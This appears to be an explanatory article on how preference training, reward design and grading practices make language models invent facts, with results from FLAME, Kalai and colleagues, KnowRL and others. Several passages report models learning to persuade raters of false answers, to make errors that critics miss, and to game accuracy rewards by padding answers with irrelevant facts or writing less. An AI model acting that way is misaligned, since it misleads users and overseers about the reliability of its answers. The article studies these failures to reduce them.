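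Their account of toxicity shows why fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers can do more damage than training it with PPO or DPO. About 5.7% of the chosen answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning teaches the model some of the toxicity in the chosen answers, whereas PPO and DPO also use the difference between the two answers, which favours less toxic language. The same could happen with facts. A chosen answer only had to be preferred to one alternative, so if both were wrong, fine-tuning still taught the model to copy a wrong answer.

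Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends, but earlier results give reason for doubt. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF on Anthropic's comparisons raised the TruthfulQA scores of their larger models. They started reinforcement learning from a model that hadn't first been trained to imitate the chosen answers, the stage that caused most of the drop in truthfulness in Li and colleagues' experiment. InstructGPT also scored higher on TruthfulQA than the model that had only imitated example answers. Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that general preference data can make small models less truthful, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause.

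### Giving raters more to go on

Developers can try to help raters catch more false answers. In the shopping experiment, the simulated customer saw what happened after the purchase before rating the advice. An assistant can't earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has an 8K screen if the customer finds out first. In practice, a developer would have another model predict the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the predictions contain mistakes, provided that the predicting model doesn't see the assistant's answer, because the assistant then can't influence the prediction.

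This works for advice with a clear and fairly quick result. It is harder to apply to a question about medieval history, where a false answer may never have a consequence the user notices.

Another approach is to have an AI critic point out possible errors before a person decides. In the earlier example, raters accepted 90% of true answers and 60% of convincing false ones. If a critic flags half of the false answers and a tenth of the true ones, and raters reject everything it flags, they will accept 81% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones. The gap grows from 30 points to 51, so the policy gains much more by answering accurately. But the critic also makes raters approve fewer true answers, and a critic with many false alarms could do more harm than good.

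The policy may also learn to make the errors that the critic misses. Wen and colleagues listed several aids for raters, including critics, debates between models, automatically generated tests and methods for breaking a task into smaller parts. They noted that researchers had mostly not tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that helps with ordinary mistakes may help less after training has removed the obvious ones.

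The researchers also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human part of Wen and colleagues' study using a leading 2026 model, and the effect could be smaller or larger. A more capable model gives fewer false answers that raters could be persuaded to accept. Getting raters to accept 30 percentage points more of a model's false answers raises approval by 12 points if the model is right 60% of the time, but by only 1.5 points if it is right 95% of the time. However, even the best models are often wrong on the hardest tasks, where a rater with ten minutes is also least likely to notice.

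## Attempts to build factual accuracy into the reward

Better raters would catch more false answers, but other parts of training also encourage false answers. Fine-tuning can teach a model to invent facts even when every example is true. Rewarding thoroughness makes answers longer, and longer answers contain more errors. Most tests also give a wrong guess the same score as "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by changing the training data or the reward. Some methods have cut false statements considerably, though sometimes mainly by making models answer more briefly or refuse more often.

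### True examples that teach a model to invent

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it warned that example answers could mislead a model, because they reflect what the writer knows rather than what the model knows. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this by having a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with a search system that supplied relevant documents. The biographies written with search were more accurate, so they looked like better training material.

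Lin and colleagues trained copies of the model on both kinds, then had each copy write 183 biographies from memory. A program split the biographies into single facts and checked each one.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| None, but with search during the test | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Imitating its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
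| Imitating biographies written with search | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| Preferring its more accurate biographies to its less accurate ones | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| Preferring biographies written with search to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The two kinds of imitation differ only slightly, but preference training with direct preference optimisation (the last row) did considerable damage. That model learned to favour the kind of detail found in documents, and kept producing it when it had no documents to draw on.

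Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can't easily learn the answers to questions about unfamiliar subjects, but it can lower its loss by learning what such answers usually look like. If the answers in its training examples are all specific names and dates, it learns to respond to unfamiliar questions with a specific name or date.

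They tested this on trivia questions. A model trained to give the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but attached to random questions, and how often it said "I don't know" in the test didn't depend on how familiar the question was. So the "I don't know" examples have to be paired with questions the model can't answer.

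### What longer answers contain

Lin and colleagues then moved to ordinary instructions and the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people, then used preference training in which the fine-tuned model, instead of human raters, scored its own answers.

| Model | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
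| After imitating human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After standard preference training as well | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Trained with FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |
| Meta's own chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

Standard preference training made the model much better at following instructions, as usually measured. An automatic judge rated its answers above those of the imitation model 72.9% of the time. The biographies it wrote got about 22% longer, gaining 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones, so roughly 70% of the added facts were false. On two other sets of factual questions, the number of wrong facts also rose, although the share of correct facts improved slightly on one of them.

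Meta's chat version, which was trained with RLHF on over a million human comparisons, made even more errors. But Meta used different data at every stage, so the extra errors can't be attributed to any particular one.

FLAME changes both stages, but only for instructions that call for facts. In the imitation stage, it replaces the human answers with the base model's own, so the examples contain little information that is new to the model. In the preference stage, it adds pairs in which one answer is more accurate than the other. Lin and colleagues left out pairs that differed by more than half a point in helpfulness on a five-point scale, so that the model wouldn't learn to be accurate by being unhelpful.

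The resulting model made more correct claims than a model with standard training, and 6.5 fewer wrong ones. The judge preferred its answers about as often as the standard model's (51.2% against 48.8%). When Lin and colleagues trained a model on only the accuracy pairs, without the usual preferences, the judge preferred its answers 40.8% of the time. More than half of the claims in FLAME's biographies were still wrong.

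### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces such errors and that the usual way of grading models lets them persist.

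Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements come from entirely accurate training text and half are random errors. Use the base model as the judge, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If the judge is wrong on a share $m$ of the test, the share of the model's own output that is false is at least

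$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often statements the judge accepts appear in the model's output and how often they appear in real text.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. Every false statement the judge accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes such statements at least as often as they turn up among the random errors. If the judge rejects some share of the true statements, rejected statements must make up the same share of a calibrated model's output. At most $|V|/|E|$ of the output can be rejected statements that are true, and the other rejected statements are false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake comes from half of the test.

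For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is only 1/364, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model that can't distinguish the real date from the others misclassifies about half the test, so nearly all the dates it generates will be false. So if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can still avoid hallucination after post-training. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements. Its $\delta$ is large because real text doesn't look like that, but post-training can move a model away from real text.

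Kalai and colleagues think that testing discourages developers from doing this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 of them right and scores 68, although it also gives 32 false answers.

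They propose to state a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering. This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the best strategy is to answer only when confidence exceeds the target. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper's text prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident would expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess is worth 0.6.

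| Confidence in the answer | Right-or-wrong grading | Target of 50% | Target of 75% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Because the instructions state the target, one model can do well at every setting, guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and declining to answer when the penalty is high. In the earlier example, with a target of 75%, the cautious model still scores 60 points and the guessing model scores $68 - 32 \times 3 = -28$.

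### Objections to the grading argument

Developers don't usually train on these benchmarks, but reinforcement learning with automatic checks commonly uses the same scoring for its rewards. Benchmark results also help developers decide which version of a model to release.

Grading is not the only suspected cause of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that reward models also learn raters' preference for confident answers, and that changing the benchmarks would not change that reward. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the grading argument alongside a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. If this limit is the main obstacle, developers can only manage hallucination and disclose it. The proof is less discouraging for a model that can decline to answer, since it can avoid false statements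 without being right about everything.

A confidence target is also only as reliable as the model's estimates of its own accuracy. Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable. A model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time would answer at a target of 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Using the penalty as a training reward could correct this, because the model would keep losing points until it became more careful.

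Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") are too simple. A biography may contain 20 true statements and 2 false ones. Some errors matter far more than others, and people often express doubt by hedging or leaving out a detail rather than refusing to answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kang and colleagues tested the principle directly with reinforcement learning on trivia and multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, so even a wild guess was better. In the other, abstaining scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the model's probability $p$ of being right was above 60%, where $2p - 3(1-p)$ is positive. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version guessed more often, while the model trained on the second abstained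 more often.

Later experiments used rewards like this on models that reason before answering. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, plus up to 1 point for the share of facts in the model's reasoning that matched an external source. They tested a 7-billion-weight model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers:

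| Model | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 61 | 234 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 122 | 173 |
| TruthRL, a rival method | 4 | 113 | 183 |
| Preference training on a stronger model's answers | 12 | 24 | 264 |

(The counts follow from the percentages that Ren and colleagues report.)

KnowRL replaced 61 wrong answers with refusals, but it didn't make the model more knowledgeable. The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted barely rose, from 2.1% to 2.8%, and it still guessed far too often for how little it knew. Counting only the points for answers and refusals, it scored −41, while refusing every question would have scored 300. Preference training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, produced a few more right answers and many more wrong ones, as FLAME would predict.

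A small reward for refusing to answer can greatly reduce errors. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for an error, so in theory a model should answer whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, wrong answers from one version of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, and correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%.

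On SimpleQA, the same version cut wrong answers from 70.6% to 5.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. It declined to answer about 94% of the questions.

Wang and colleagues found that models learn to decline questions faster than they learn to answer them correctly. During training, another model's errors dropped sharply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy started to rise only after that. They also trained a model with half of the prompts telling it to answer "I don't know" when appropriate. When they tested it without that instruction, it didn't decline a single unanswerable question. They therefore advise developers to keep the instruction in the system prompt, but someone who edits the prompt could then remove the caution by accident.

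### Checking claims during training

Answers to short questions can be compared with known answers, but rewarding accuracy in essays requires a way to check the claims in them. Looking up every claim during reinforcement learning is slow, so Kang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the results of those checks. The model was meant to add 2 points for each correct claim and subtract 3 for each wrong one.

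A reward model can also lack the knowledge to judge a fact. If an invented fact has a 20% chance of being true but the reward model estimates 80%, it values the fact at $2 \times 0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 1$ point, when the expected value is −2. The policy then learns to include facts of that kind. Underestimating the chance that a fact is true does less harm, because the policy only leaves out something true.

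Kang and colleagues therefore built what they call a conservative reward model. They started with Llama 2, a base model with 7 billion weights, and trained the reward model on text that the same base model had written. The base model is usually wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text learned to score such claims too highly, because many of the unfamiliar claims in that text were true.

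On biographies and plot summaries, the policy trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false claims than the policy trained with the other reward model, and about as many true ones. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, a model with only supervised fine-tuning set the story in a fictional town called Eastport and got one of the two sisters' names wrong. The policy trained with the conservative reward model said the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

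Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, checked the answers during training. They first collected web pages relevant to each practice prompt. A larger model then compared each of the policy's answers with those pages, giving it 1 point if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. An answer of "I don't know" also earned 1 point.

They compared this all-or-nothing reward with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. One, VeriScore, rewards each answer according to the share of its claims that the sources support. In another, a model rates the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10.

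| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score for general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference training for accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

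Rewarding general quality increased false claims in long answers by 3.5 points in one model and by 1.9 points in a smaller one. These increases are modest, and a model, not a person, judged the answers. The judge's scoring helps to explain the increases. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's score by only 0.1 out of 10.

VeriScore reduced false claims nearly as much as the all-or-nothing reward did, but the model became noticeably worse at general chat. Under VeriScore, an answer with five true and five false claims scores 50%. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 75% without correcting any of the false ones. The all-or-nothing reward gives both answers 0. Chen and colleagues saw models exploit VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts and by making safe, general statements.

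The all-or-nothing reward also misses some errors. It penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail goes unpenalised if none of the collected pages mentions it. The final evaluation counted a claim as correct only if the sources supported it, so the improvement doesn't depend on counting unsupported claims as correct.

### Answers that only look more accurate

A model can lower its error count by writing less. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke the company's rules, using a reward that depended only on the final verdict. During training, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and measured factual errors declined. Liu and colleagues concluded that the improvement was largely an illusion, because shorter explanations contain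 fewer statements that could be wrong.

Detecting this problem requires the number of correct claims, not just their share, and Chen and colleagues reported both. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the model had mostly dropped false ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training also removed some true claims. It raised the share of correct claims in the Qwen model's answers to long factual questions from 89.9% to 96.2%, but halved the total number of claims, so the number of correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 11.

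Their scoring of whole answers is even more misleading, because it counted an answer with no claims as fully correct. By that measure, accuracy on biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of those questions, so refusals could account for most of the rise.

Chen and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to prevent empty answers. Their reward gives full marks for "I don't know", so a model could earn the maximum by declining every question. With a penalty of 0.001, one model learned to write answers too short to be useful. Tripling the penalty fixed this. The researchers also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

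Even then, the more cautious model gave fewer correct answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 27.5% of the time. Per 100 questions, it gave about 22 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. That trade is good for someone who can't check the answers but poor for an expert who would spot the errors anyway. Training hadn't erased the model's knowledge, because its accuracy stayed the same when Chen and colleagues made it answer every question.

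Forcing answers to be more detailed brings the errors back. When Wang and colleagues penalised answers that made fewer claims than the original model's, the number of claims rose again, but accuracy was lower than with either of the other two penalties they compared.

### Does training to reason increase hallucination?

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that did worse on one hallucination test than their predecessor o1. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes the test, PersonQA, as questions about people based on publicly available facts. Willison (2025) reproduced the results and noted that OpenAI seemed to have published nothing more about how the test worked. He wasn't sure the test justified the dozens of headlines that followed.

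| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Score if each error cost 1 point | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Score if each error cost 3 points | −0.01 | −0.40 | −1.08 |

(The last two rows apply Kalai and colleagues' scoring to OpenAI's figures, assuming that both percentages are shares of all the questions.)

On that assumption, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and o3 attempted 92%. The newer model, o3, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so it scores better under right-or-wrong grading but worse once errors carry a penalty. The models might have answered less often if they had known about a penalty, so these scores describe only the answers they gave. All three are reasoning models, so the figures can't show that reasoning causes hallucination.

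Studies disagree on whether reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tested six pairs of models on three benchmarks and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more. They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, R1, got wrong, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer does nothing to discourage such steps.

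*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the answer depends on how the models are trained. Four models trained with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning and then reinforcement learning answered factual questions more accurately than their non-reasoning counterparts. Models trained with only one of these stages did worse.

This explains part of the disagreement. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were trained only to imitate R1's reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own, so poor results from them would be consistent with both studies. The findings conflict only on the other two, R1 and QwQ-32B, which had much fuller training.

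The tests also differed. Li and Ng mostly used questions that invite misconceptions or ask the model to spot a false answer, while the results for the four complete models measure correct answers to factual questions. A model can improve on that measure and still hallucinate more, as o3 did. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) reviewed both studies in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* and regard the question as open for models with complete training. Liu and colleagues' moderation models give another reason for doubt, because supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning kept the models' explanations well structured but increased the invented facts in them.

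If false reasoning steps are the problem, a developer could check those too. Li and Ng's method compares each sentence of the reasoning with a reference text. If the answer is right but a sentence in the reasoning contradicts the reference, the program makes that sentence less probable and reinforces the rest. They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical results.

Wang and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. Checking all the reasoning helped when the model had a document to work from but hurt its answers to open questions, possibly because the checker penalised tentative ideas that the model later corrected.

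### Leading chatbots in 2026

The newer methods come from experiments on small models, and it isn't known how much the leading developers use them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with web search switched off.

In one test, models had to identify a scientist from a description that fitted two similar people and a further fact that ruled one of them out. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. The other test had 500 questions about everyday choices, each with a tempting wrong option. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

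Hu and colleagues designed the questions to mislead, so these rates don't show how often models hallucinate in general. Choosing to walk to the car wash is also closer to a reasoning mistake than to an invented fact. But the scientist test shows a limit of rewarding a model for recognizing which facts it has learned. In many cases, a model picked the wrong person even though it answered correctly when asked separately about the deciding fact. Training it to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar subjects wouldn't prevent these errors.

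Hu and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with search on, so their figures don't show how much it would help. Search can help a lot with facts that a model lacks. In Lin and colleagues' biographies, it raised the share of correct facts from 39% to 55% for a Llama 2 model that had not been fine-tuned, though nearly 16 facts per biography were still wrong. Search would probably help less with the scientist questions, where the model often had the fact already, and a model doesn't need it to work out that a car wash requires a car. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing.
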